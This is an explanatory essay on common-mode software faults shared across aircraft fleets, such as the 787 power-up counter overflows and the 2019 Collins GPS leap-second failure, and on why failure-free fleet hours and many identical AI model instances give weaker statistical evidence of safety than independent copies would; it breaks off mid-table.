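# Software faults shared by a whole aircraft fleet, and what they imply for AI models that run as many copies

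## Why copies of the same software do not fail independently

A common-mode fault is a defect present in every copy of a design, so the same condition can make all the copies fail in the same way. Software is especially prone to such faults because copying a program reproduces its mistakes exactly. A modern airliner depends on software for its flight controls, electrical supply and much else. The manufacturer loads the same program into every aircraft of the type, and often into several backup computers aboard each one. An airline can therefore fly for years without trouble and still have a defect in every aircraft it owns. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run very large numbers of copies of a single model, which raises a similar problem.

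### Faults, failures and triggers

Engineers distinguish a defect from the failure it can cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, such as a wrong line of code or a cracked solder joint. A fault leads to a failure by producing an error, which is a wrong value somewhere inside the system. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it.

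A fault can therefore sit in a program for years without causing a failure. It is then a latent fault (Avižienis and colleagues use the word "dormant"), and the condition that turns it into a failure is its trigger. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that adds one to a counter every time it runs. Once the counter reaches its maximum of 65,535, the next run returns it to zero and the program produces a wrong output. Anyone who had watched 65,535 correct runs would feel sure of the program, but the next run would fail because of a fault that was there from the start. A counter in the generator-control software of the Boeing 787 had the same kind of weakness.

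Most of the mathematics of reliability was developed for physical parts. Metal corrodes and fatigues, and no two parts are made exactly alike, so parts of the same design wear out at different times. Statistics on old parts then predict the behaviour of new ones fairly well. Daniels and Tudor point out that software has none of these mechanisms. Any fault in a program was there when it was delivered, and it is in the same place in every copy.

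*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a common arrangement of backup computers, in which three computers perform the same calculation and a voter settles on a single output. If an energetic particle flips a bit in one computer's chip (a single-event upset), the other two still agree and outvote it. But when the mistake is in the program itself, all three computers produce the same wrong answer, and the voter passes it on.

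### What a second copy is worth

Take two channels, meaning two computers either of which can do the job alone. Each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so its probability of failing in any given hour is 10⁻⁴. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is the product of the two:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million.

This multiplication is valid only if the failure of one channel makes the failure of the other no more likely. The general rule is that the probability of a double failure equals the probability that the first channel fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If both run the same program on the same input, and the failure is a software fault, the second number is 1:

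10⁻⁴ × 1 = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

The second channel adds nothing, and neither would a third copy of the program, although three independent channels would bring the figure down to 10⁻¹².

Real channels fail because of both independent hardware faults and faults in the software they share. Even a small share of software failures makes a pair fail far more often than multiplying the channels' failure rates would suggest. Suppose each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, and 99 in 100 of those failures are independent hardware failures while the remaining one comes from the shared program. The software then causes double failures at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ an hour, compared with about 10⁻⁸ from hardware. The pair fails about once in a million hours, roughly a hundred times as often as the independent calculation gives. Nearly all of those double failures come from the software, so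 better hardware would barely help.

The conditional probability of 1 does not hold for every software fault. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which can be reproduced at will, from elusive faults, which are triggered by rare combinations of the program's internal state and the requests it receives. They judge most of the faults left in large, complex software to be elusive. Two copies whose internal states differ slightly may not both meet the conditions that trigger an elusive fault, and identical channels have proved adequate against such faults where the system can return to an earlier state and try again. Identical channels do not protect against solid design faults, which require channels with separate designs. For software faults in general, the conditional probability therefore lies somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 1, and it depends a good deal on how similar the two copies'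 circumstances are.

### Where the copies are

Copies of the same software exist at three levels: the backup computers in one aircraft, the aircraft in one fleet, and different aircraft types that share a component. The calculation for the two channels applies to the backup computers, where a common-mode fault can disable a function and all its backups together.

A fleet's average failure rate can hide the risk that many aircraft will fail at once. If 1,000 aircraft are in the air and each has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of a software failure in a given hour, independent failures will occur in about one hour in ten, usually in a single aircraft. If instead one trigger, such as a date, reaches all the aircraft together, 9,999 hours in 10,000 pass without any failure, and in the remaining hour all 1,000 aircraft fail. The average is 0.1 failures an hour in both cases, but in the second case there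 are no earlier failures to warn of the hour when the whole fleet fails.

A shared fault need not make every copy fail at the same time. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, happened more than four months apart. According to Daniels and Tudor, the software met its written requirements, but the requirements were unsafe because they led the software to trim the aircraft fully nose-down after one sensor failed.

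When manufacturers reuse a component in several aircraft types, any fault in it spreads to all of them. Avižienis and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf components may contain unknown faults and come with incomplete or incorrect specifications. Reused software may also fail in new conditions even if it worked well in the old ones. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket accident, in which a small change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

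When a defect is in the design, repairing one aircraft leaves all the others unsafe. Aviation authorities can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. According to Daniels, the European and US authorities both issued emergency directives on 28 November 2025 in the A320 recall, which concerned one version of flight-control software used on the A319, A320 and A321.

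### The one-in-a-billion target

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States, and *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is its current guidance on showing that their systems are safe enough. A failure condition counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Every such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to log a billion hours.

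The number has a fairly rough origin, which the FAA recounts. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard against a common total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided:

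10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each condition.

The figure does not come from what a test could demonstrate. The FAA does not treat it as a goal for accident rates. A manufacturer whose calculations meet the figure has still not done enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Two independent channels, with a combined failure probability of 10⁻⁸, still miss this target by a factor of ten. Three independent channels meet it by a wide margin, but three copies of one faulty program have a combined failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and miss it by a factor of 100,000.

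The rule also has a part with no number in it. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA counts as a single failure any set of failures whose independence the manufacturer cannot show. Two computers that one software fault could disable thus count, for that fault, as one. The FAA's definition of redundancy likewise requires independent means of performing a function, which a second copy of the program does not supply against a fault in the program. (Its term "latent failure" means something other than a latent fault: a failure that has already happened without anyone detecting it.)

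Safety engineers usually reach figures such as 10⁻⁹ by multiplying larger probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. Common-cause analysis checks that assumption, and the FAA divides it into three studies. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine equipment installed close together, where a problem in one unit could damage its neighbours. In a particular risk analysis, they trace everything that an outside event, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre, could affect at once. In a common mode analysis, they look for anything that could cause several of the failures they treated as independent, including a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance.

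Common mode analysis covers shared software. It can show that two computers run the same program and that a mistake in it would affect both. It is harder to determine whether the program contains a mistake and how likely the mistake is to be triggered.

### Why certified software has no failure rate

US certification relies on finding and correcting design errors, rather than on measuring how often the program fails and putting that number into the calculation. For a simple system, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing as a way to find these errors. If a system is so complex that nobody can determine all its possible states, or that exhaustive testing would take an impractical number of tests, manufacturers may instead use development assurance. This is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work is more rigorous when a malfunction would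 have more severe consequences.

The guidelines for software are in DO-178C, a standard from the aviation standards body RTCA. Manufacturers develop each program to a "software level" that reflects how severe the consequences of a failure would be. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that such a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard also gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because the committee did not trust the available methods. A program at the strictest level has therefore passed the most demanding checks, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

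Not everyone accepts this. IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software, and the researchers Ladkin and Littlewood have defended the statistical approach. According to Daniels and Tudor, who reject their argument, Ladkin and Littlewood grant that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. They argue that the failures can still be treated as random in time because nobody knows when the circumstances will recur. Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, but this chance changes with the program's stored state and its surroundings, as the counter shows.

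The dispute matters less for copies than it might seem, because even a trigger that arrives at a random moment may reach every copy at once. Multiplying the copies' failure probabilities would then still be invalid.

Daniels and Tudor defend the existing method by pointing to nearly 30 years of service under DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B. They know of no airliner loss in passenger service that investigators attributed to such software failing to implement its requirements correctly. This record is impressive, but Daniels helped write DO-178C and, more importantly, the record excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong, such as those of the 737 MAX. A wrong requirement affects every copy, just as a wrong line of code does.

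### The question for shared software and AI models

Every running copy of an AI model, or instance, uses the same weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Any weakness that training left in the weights is therefore present in every instance. However, the instances won't necessarily all fail together, because each has its own input and random sampling.

Someone who has to approve shared software, whether in an aircraft or an AI model, often has a long record of its trouble-free operation. How strongly that record supports a claim of safety depends on what the copies share and what could trigger a fault in them, so both must be identified before anyone can calculate what the trouble-free hours show. The approver can then decide whether backups must run different software, how to release a change without exposing every copy at once, and how to contain a fault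 that is already in the whole fleet. For AI models, someone must also measure to what extent instances with the same weights fail together before anyone can judge how much evidence of safety millions of interactions provide.

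## Identify what the copies share and what triggers the fault

Two copies of a program fail together only if the condition that triggers their shared fault reaches both of them. A counter that starts at power-up can disable every backup on one aircraft while other aircraft work normally. A calendar date reaches the whole fleet at once. An unusual input affects only the aircraft that receive it, and an energetic particle strikes a single chip.

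A list of what the copies share should include the program version, the operating system, the incoming data and the time at which the copies start. The security company IOActive (2020) describes the computing cabinets of the Boeing 787, each of which holds eight general processing modules. Each module is an independent computer, but all of them have the same hardware and core operating system. They host functions as different as landing-gear indication, thrust management and flight management. Each function's program runs in its own partition, so a mistake in one should not disturb the others, but a mistake in the operating system could affect all of them.

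### Time since power-up

The 787 has six generator control units, computers that manage its electrical generators. Four of them, the main units, serve the generators mounted on the engines. In April 2015 Boeing warned airlines of a software fault found in laboratory testing. After 248 days of continuous power, a counter inside each unit overflows, meaning it passes the largest number it can hold, and the unit goes into failsafe mode. According to an FAA directive that took effect on 1 May 2015, if the four main units started up at the same time, all four enter failsafe mode together after 248 days of continuous power. The aircraft then loses all its alternating-current (AC) power, whatever the phase of flight, and the crew could lose control.

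Failsafe mode is sensible when one unit fails alone, because the other generators still supply power, but it is dangerous when the same counter takes all four units out of action at once.

Neither of the FAA's two directives on this fault gives the size of the counter, but 248 days is a telling number. A common way of storing whole numbers in 32 bits allows values up to 2³¹ − 1. If such a counter starts at zero and goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it overflows after:

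2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836.48 seconds

21,474,836.48 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = 248.55 days.

The match is close enough to make this the likely explanation, though it remains an inference.

A Boeing spokesman told Avionics Today (2015) that the company had observed the problem only in the laboratory, after eight months of continuous power, which he said would be "highly unusual" in service. Boeing had delivered 258 of the aircraft since 2011, and maintenance records showed that airlines had already turned the power off and on again in every aircraft in service. Ordinary maintenance had unintentionally kept the aircraft from running long enough to trigger the fault. A larger fleet maintained the same way would have had an equally clean service record.

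The FAA nevertheless acted without the usual period for public comment. It required airlines to switch off each aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, and gave them seven days to deal with any aircraft that was already overdue. The job takes about an hour, and the FAA estimated its cost at $85. The interval leaves some margin for human error, since an airline that missed one shutdown but did the next on time would switch off the power on day 240.

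A shutdown resets the counter but leaves the fault in place. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required a permanent fix, giving airlines 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install new software in all six units. Once an aircraft had the new software, it no longer needed the repeated shutdowns. Airlines also had to update other programs on the aircraft beforehand or at the same time. The deadline fell more than four and a half years after Boeing's warning, but airlines could install the software earlier by following instructions that Boeing first issued in December 2015.

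The timing of such a failure follows a simple rule:

time of failure = time of power-up + 248 days.

The units in one aircraft usually draw their power from the same supply and start together, so they also fail together. Different aircraft start at different times. Suppose airlines left 250 aircraft switched on without a break and their start dates were spread evenly over 250 days. About one aircraft a day would then lose its AC power. That would be a disaster for each aircraft, but the first failure would warn airlines while they still had time to reset most of the fleet.

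This protection depends on the start dates staying scattered. If a grounding or a software installation led every airline to restart its aircraft in the same week, and the airlines then left them running, the failures would also occur within one week.

The 787's three flight control modules had a fault similar to the one in its generator units. After 22 days of continuous power, all three could reset at once, and the control surfaces would briefly stop responding to the pilots. An FAA directive of December 2016 required airlines to cycle the power of either the whole aircraft or the three modules at least every 21 days. In October 2020, an FAA rule replaced this stopgap with new flight-control software and also covered other deficiencies in the modules' software.

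On the Airbus A350, the interval was short enough for the fault to appear in service. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered a stopgap in *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2017), after some of the aircraft's electronic systems lost communication with its data network. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, a little over six days. Airlines reported effects ranging from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a function. EASA gave them 30 days to make a first reset on the ground and then required another at least every 149 hours, which, unlike the 120-day limit for the 787, leaves no room for a missed reset.

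The affected functions ran on common computing and data-collection modules, so a fault in the modules' own software could reach several functions at once. EASA attributes the problem to an "internal timer" without giving its size. (2²⁹ thousandths of a second is 149.13 hours, which may or may not be a coincidence.)

EASA revised the order in *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2018), after Airbus had developed new software for both kinds of module. An aircraft with the new software no longer needs the resets, but airlines may choose to continue the resets instead of installing it. Aircraft that leave the factory with the corrected software are exempt. The revision is dated July 2018, but the year is probably a mistake, because the revision cites a bulletin from August 2018 and took effect in July 2019. The trade publication FlightGlobal noted that similar timer problems had appeared in the engine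 power-management systems of the Airbus A380.

A third fault on the 787 is less visible than the other two. The FAA's directive of March 2020 concerns the common core system, the central computing system that includes the processing modules. After 51 days of continuous power, the system may stop checking whether data on the aircraft's network are out of date. This may have no immediate effect, but if a network switch then fails as well, old values for airspeed, altitude, attitude or engine operation can reach the displays as though they were current. The possible results listed by the FAA include misleading attitude on both pilots' displays, and misleading airspeed on both displays together with the loss of the stall or overspeed warning. When both displays show the same old data, their agreement falsely reassures the pilots.

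Boeing reported this fault to the FAA, whose *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) counts 961 aircraft worldwide. The notice gives the limit as "51 days (1,000 hours)", although 51 days is 1,224 hours. The FAA does not explain what happens inside the software, and this time the cause cannot be inferred from the limit, because 2³² milliseconds is 49.7 days, which is not close enough to 51.

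The notice adds that no rule at the time required airlines to power-cycle the whole aircraft at least every 51 days. The 21-day order for the flight control modules was still in force, but airlines could comply by restarting those modules alone. Airlines that power-cycled the whole aircraft were probably also protected against the 51-day fault. A regular restart can therefore hide undiscovered faults, which may appear if the restarts stop once the known fault is fixed. An approver should find out what else the restart resets before ending the routine.

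### Calendar date or position

When a date triggers the fault, every copy fails at the same time, however long each has been running. Some of these dates are public knowledge. *GPS Week Number Rollover*, a page on the US government's website for the Global Positioning System (GPS), explains that the main civil signal transmits the week number in 10 bits, so the number returns to zero after week 1,023, about every 20 years. It did so in August 1999 and again on 6 April 2019, when many devices not properly designed for the change had problems.

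Two months later, a less obvious date caused GPS receivers made by Collins Aerospace to fail. Collins Aerospace (2020) told customers that a software design error made two models, the GPS-4000S and the GLU-2100, misinterpret information about a leap second, the extra second that timekeepers occasionally add to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. The receivers then failed to find any satellites after power-up.

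No leap second was due. The timekeeping specialist Van Baak (2019), in *aircraft GPS receivers hit by leap second bug*, worked out a probable explanation within days. GPS satellites identify the week of a leap second with an 8-bit number, which repeats every 256 weeks. A receiver that relied on this number alone could not tell a leap second 128 weeks in the past from one 128 weeks in the future. The most recent leap second came just before 1 January 2017, and Collins expected its receivers to work again from 16 June 2019:

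896 days ÷ 7 = exactly 128 weeks.

Van Baak pointed out that the satellites were also transmitting two values for the difference between GPS time and civil time, one for before the leap second and one for after. Both were 18 seconds, so the receivers should have ignored the week number. He thought both the programmer and the tester had made a mistake. He added that some receivers had a similar problem between 1998 and 2005, another long stretch without a leap second, so a test could have reproduced that earlier case.

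The fault struck quite different kinds of aircraft within the same few days. FlightGlobal's *Collins GPS outage grounds regional flights* reported hundreds of cancellations, mainly among US regional carriers. Delta cancelled more than 100 flights on 8 and 9 June, and Bombardier said that the fault affected "a large portion" of its CRJ regional jets. It also affected 14 of the 20 Boeing 717s that Hawaiian Airlines had in service. Those 14 had just received new Collins receivers in an upgrade that the FAA required, so a safety requirement had given most of the airline's 717s a new common-mode fault. Flying's *Collins GPS & ADS-B Receivers Struck By Failure Modes* reported the same fault in business jets. The operators had little in common apart from a supplier, and an airline that looked only at its own type of aircraft could have missed the risk.

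The FAA heard from carriers in Europe and North America, but no flight had to divert. This may be because the fault appeared at power-up, when an aircraft is normally on the ground. The date was only part of the trigger. A receiver also had to start up during the bad week, so one that was already tracking satellites may have been unaffected.

Aircraft without GPS could still navigate by older means. According to NBAA (2019), the US business-aviation association, the FAA let affected aircraft fly along traditional airways using radio beacons, and separately let them fly at or below about 28,000 feet. NBAA also said that an aircraft's transponder could appear to have failed even though its basic functions were working, because the GPS receiver supplied its position data.

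Collins said the fault would stop occurring on 16 June but that some receivers would need further work, the pilots' association AOPA reported in *Collins Aerospace seeks fix for GPS reception problem*. A new satellite update that day restored many GPS-4000S units. But the design was still flawed after the trigger ended, and some units of that model lost GPS again in June 2020.

A position can trigger a fault in several aircraft at about the same time, much as a date can, when they travel together. In February 2007 a group of F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reported that a fault disabled the navigation systems of six jets and hindered their communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Several pilots tried and failed to restart the systems, and the jets flew back to Hawaii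 with tanker aircraft to refuel them.

The failure is well documented, but the trigger is less certain. In *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, Johnson (2007), an Air Force public affairs officer, confirmed a software problem in the navigation system but did not mention the date line. When FlightGlobal asked about it, the Air Force declined to give specifics, citing security. The Air Force's account does not support the often repeated claim that the jets lost all their systems. That claim comes from a retired general's remarks on CNN, which Defense Industry Daily reprinted in *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*.

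An Air Force spokesman told Computerwoche, in *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, that six of the 12 aircraft on the way malfunctioned. If the date line was the trigger, those six may have reached it first, but none of these accounts explains the difference. The mechanism is also a guess. Most likely, a program subtracted one longitude from another without allowing for the jump from 180° west to 180° east near the line, and got a change of 360°. Such a fault would explain why restarting did not help, since the aircraft would still be in the same place, whereas a restart does cure a counter that has run too long.

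The F-22's earlier flights provided little evidence about how it would handle a Pacific crossing. The aircraft had come from Virginia, and its most recent deployment had been to Alaska. Once engineers had a fix, the Air Force applied it to the whole fleet of about 87 aircraft, including those that had never left the United States, because they all carried the same software.

### Rare input

Other faults can stay hidden until someone enters a particular item of data. In 2019 the FAA received reports of three incidents on Boeing 737s flying to Barrow, Alaska. When the pilots selected an instrument approach to the runway there, all six main display screens went blank and stayed blank until the pilots selected a different runway. The FAA's directive of December 2019 traced the failure to runways that point due west, with a true heading of 270°. Only seven such runways in the world, in the United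 States, Colombia and Guyana, had the combination of latitude and longitude that blanked the screens.

The fault also required one particular version of the display software and a recent version of the flight management computer software. Tests of either program with an older version of the other would not have revealed the problem. Having six screens gave no protection, because the same software drove all six and they all received the same runway selection. The small standby display and the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight, kept working.

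The directive applied to every 737 of the generation before the 737 MAX, 1,739 of them on the US register. Most of those aircraft had landed only at other runways, so their successful landings gave no evidence about the runways that triggered the fault. A fault of this kind could go unnoticed through millions of landings and then appear every time a crew selected one particular approach. It would rarely affect many aircraft at once unless they were all heading for the same runway. The risk of simultaneous failure is greater when one source sends the same data to a whole fleet. The leap-second information that disabled the Collins receivers was also an unusual input, but the satellites transmitted it to everyone.

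As a stopgap, the FAA prohibited crews from selecting the seven runways on aircraft with the faulty combination of programs. Airlines had already removed the faulty display software from aircraft that flew scheduled services to those airports, so the order mainly affected diversions and business flights.

In a follow-up directive in 2024, the FAA made corrected software mandatory, even for aircraft that never flew to the seven runways. It exempted aircraft with an older version of the display software, which did not contain the error. Southwest Airlines had asked for this exemption because the new version would have forced it to disable the head-up display on 15 per cent of its fleet. Aircraft of the same type therefore ran different versions of the software, and only some had the fault. An approver needs the version numbers, because the aircraft type alone does not show which aircraft share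 the same software.

### Chance

A single-event upset, in which a particle flips a bit in one computer, does not depend on a particular date or input. But if the program lacks a check that would catch the flipped bit, every copy shares that vulnerability. Engineers suspected a particle strike in the incident behind the A320 recall of November 2025. Because each strike affects only one computer, a fleet will usually have scattered failures that give some warning of the weakness.

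A radiation storm weakens this independence, because it raises the rate of strikes for every aircraft in the air. Suppose that each of two computers normally has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of an upset in any given hour, and that a storm raises it to 10⁻² during one hour in 10,000. (These numbers are invented for the illustration.) The probability that both computers suffer an upset in the same hour has two parts:

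ordinary hours: 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

storm hours: 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.

The total rate of double failures is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The storm adds only 1 per cent to a single computer's average failure rate, but it doubles the rate of double failures. An engineer who measured the average rate and squared it would therefore predict only about half of the double failures. Even so, if 1,000 aircraft were in the air with one such computer each, only about 10 of the computers would suffer an upset during the storm hour.

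### Checking for a trigger that nobody has found

Nobody can list the triggers of undiscovered faults, but an approver can check how much testing and service have covered. For timers, the approver can compare the longest unbroken run of any single copy with the longest run the rules allow. Boeing found the generator fault by keeping equipment on for eight months in a laboratory, but testers can find such faults sooner by starting a counter close to its maximum. Dates are even easier to test because a simulator can supply them years in advance. Inputs are harder because they occur in so many combinations, but testers of the 737's software could at least have tried every runway in its navigation database.

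Several of these faults occurred only when two conditions were present together, such as a date and a restart, or a timer and a failed switch, so testing each condition separately would not have exposed the full effect. The table compares the cases.

| Trigger | What fails together | Service record beforehand | How the fault was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 days since power-up (787 generator control) | All four main units in one aircraft, if they started together | No failures | Laboratory test lasting eight months |
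| 22 days since power-up (787 flight control) | All three modules in one aircraft | Not clear from the directive | Reports to the FAA that a module resets after 22 days |
| 149 hours since power-up (A350) | Several avionics functions in one aircraft | Losses of communication | Reports from airlines, followed by analysis |
| 51 days since power-up, plus a failed network switch (787 core system) | Flight data on both pilots' displays | The FAA cites no failure in service | Boeing reported it; the FAA does not say how it came to light |
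| A start-up in the week of 9 June 2019 (Collins GPS) | Receivers in many types of aircraft on two continents | Normal until that week | Widespread failures in service |
| Crossing the date line, according to press reports (F-22) | Six aircraft flying in one group | No overseas deployment | First attempt to cross the Pacific |
| Selecting one of seven runways (737 displays) | All six main screens in one aircraft | Normal at other runways | Three incidents at Barrow |
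| Particle strike | Usually one unit; more across the fleet during a radiation storm | Scattered single failures | Investigation of individual upsets |

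## Calculate what trouble-free fleet hours can show

A fleet's record of trouble-free hours is often the largest body of evidence about its software. The usual failure-rate calculation treats every hour as an independent test. When every aircraft runs a copy of the same program, this can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### The bound from a failure-free record

Suppose a unit fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and nothing that happens in one hour affects any other. The probability that T hours pass without a failure is:

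e^(−λT).

If λ is large, a long record without failures would take extraordinary luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of λ that would give such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ T, or about 3/T.

A record of 30,000 failure-free hours gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. Lowering that bound to the target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour, requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs 30 million hours a year, so it would need 100 years.

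The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. According to *Certified Control* (2021), they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. (The rule gives 300 million miles for exactly that rate, so the human rate is probably rounded.) At the time, Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million miles.

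### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from the early 1990s showed that this is far beyond what a test programme could achieve. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, and that one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

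Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether engineers could reach the target sooner by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed faults from six programs one at a time. For one program, the trend reached the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

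The exception is a program that rarely has to act and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually need more time for each input, and that every answer needs checking.

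Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an assessor with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program survives another t hours after T hours without failure is:

T ÷ (T + t).

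A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion, it must already have run for a billion.

An assessor who starts with strong confidence in the program can make a stronger claim, but most of that claim comes from the initial confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the assessor wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000. The assessor essentially has to believe the program has that chance before the test begins.

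They do not think the one-in-a-billion requirement is excessive. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers express the other risks as numbers.

Daniels and Tudor, who oppose the statistical approach, point out that even IEC 61508 says extremely low failure rates are difficult to demonstrate by testing.

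Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so it does not depend on one extremely reliable program. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A separate safety mechanism must then provide the rest of the protection.

### Hours that never reach the trigger

The calculations so far assume a constant failure rate. A timer fault has a rate of zero until the counter overflows, and then failure is certain. Imagine 500 aircraft with the 787's generator-control fault. Airlines keep them powered for two years but switch each one off at least every 120 days. Ignoring the short shutdowns, the fleet logs:

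500 × 2 × 8,760 = 8.76 million hours.

The bound is 3 ÷ 8.76 million, or about 3.4 in 10 million per hour. The arithmetic is correct, but all those hours come from the first 120 days after a restart, so they provide no evidence about day 248. One unit left running in a laboratory for 248 days would expose the fault after only 5,952 hours.

Butler and Finelli warn in a footnote that if the probability of failure changes with time, engineers must estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate. In practice, an approver can divide the record into bands by time since power-up and calculate a bound for each. The imaginary fleet has millions of hours in the bands up to 120 days and none after that, so its record gives no bound for later times.

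The same method works for other conditions. Suppose a fleet has made 10 million successful approaches, but only 300 of them to a particular group of runways. The bound is 3 in 10 million for approaches in general but 1 in 100 for that group. The general bound would mislead anyone about to open a route to one of those runways.

### How shared conditions shrink the sample

Even when the fleet has met the trigger conditions, many copies may have met them at the same moment. Let x be the conditions that the copies share at one time, such as the date, the level of radiation or the data satellites are transmitting. The failure propensity, q(x), is the probability that a copy fails under conditions x, and it is the same for every copy because the copies are identical. For a Collins receiver that started up during the bad week in June 2019, q was close to 1, and in most other weeks it was close to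 0.

The average failure probability, p, is the average of q(x) over all the conditions. Suppose that, once x is fixed, only chance differences between copies decide which of them fail. Two copies then both fail with probability q(x)², and averaging over the conditions gives:

P(both fail) = average of q(x)² = p² + Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of q, a measure of how much it changes from one condition to another. Independent copies would both fail with probability p². A variance cannot be negative, so changing conditions can only make double failures more common.

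The correlation between two copies, written ρ, expresses the same effect on a scale from 0 to 1:

ρ = Var(q) ÷ [p(1 − p)].

If q is the same in every condition, ρ is 0 and the copies fail independently. If q is always either 0 or 1, ρ is 1 and either all the copies fail or all of them work. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect even in programs written by separate teams, because an input that makes one program fail is probably difficult for the others too.

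Even a small correlation between failures can account for most of the risk of a double failure. When p is small, the probability of a double failure is roughly p² + ρp, so correlation contributes more than chance whenever ρ is larger than p. With p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.001, a double failure is about 11 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent.

Correlation also reduces the value of a large sample. Suppose an approver watches n copies for one hour under the same conditions and estimates p from the fraction that fail. If the copies were independent, the variance of this fraction would be p(1 − p) ÷ n. Correlation adds a term for every pair of copies, which gives:

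variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The effective sample size is the number of independent copies that would give the same variance:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.001, a million copies are worth:

1,000,000 ÷ (1 + 999,999 × 0.001) = about 999 independent copies.

| Copies observed together | Effective sample size when ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 909 |
| 1 million | 999 |
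| 1 billion | Just under 1,000 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 1,000 here. Adding copies beyond the first few thousand provides almost no more information, but observing them under new conditions does provide useful information. If each hour brought a fresh set of conditions, 100 hours with a million copies would equal about 99,900 independent observations.

The formula describes how precisely the observed fraction estimates the average failure probability, but it is only a rough guide to what an absence of failures shows. Suppose q is 2 per cent for 95 per cent of the time and zero for the rest, which again gives a correlation of about 0.001. An approver who checks a million copies at one moment has a 5 per cent chance of choosing a moment when q is zero and seeing no failures. By the usual standard, a check with no failures therefore cannot rule out an average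 failure probability of 1.9 per cent. The 3/T rule, applied to the effective sample size, would have given an upper bound of only 0.3 per cent.

### Two fleets with the same average failure rate

The difference between separate and simultaneous failures is greatest when no failures have been recorded. In two hypothetical fleets, each with 1,000 aircraft operating continuously, every aircraft has a one-in-a-million chance of failure in any hour. The aircraft in one fleet fail separately, while in the other a single trigger disables every aircraft at once, on average once in a million hours. Over ten years, or 87,600 hours, the fleets compare as follows.

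| | Aircraft fail separately | All aircraft fail together |
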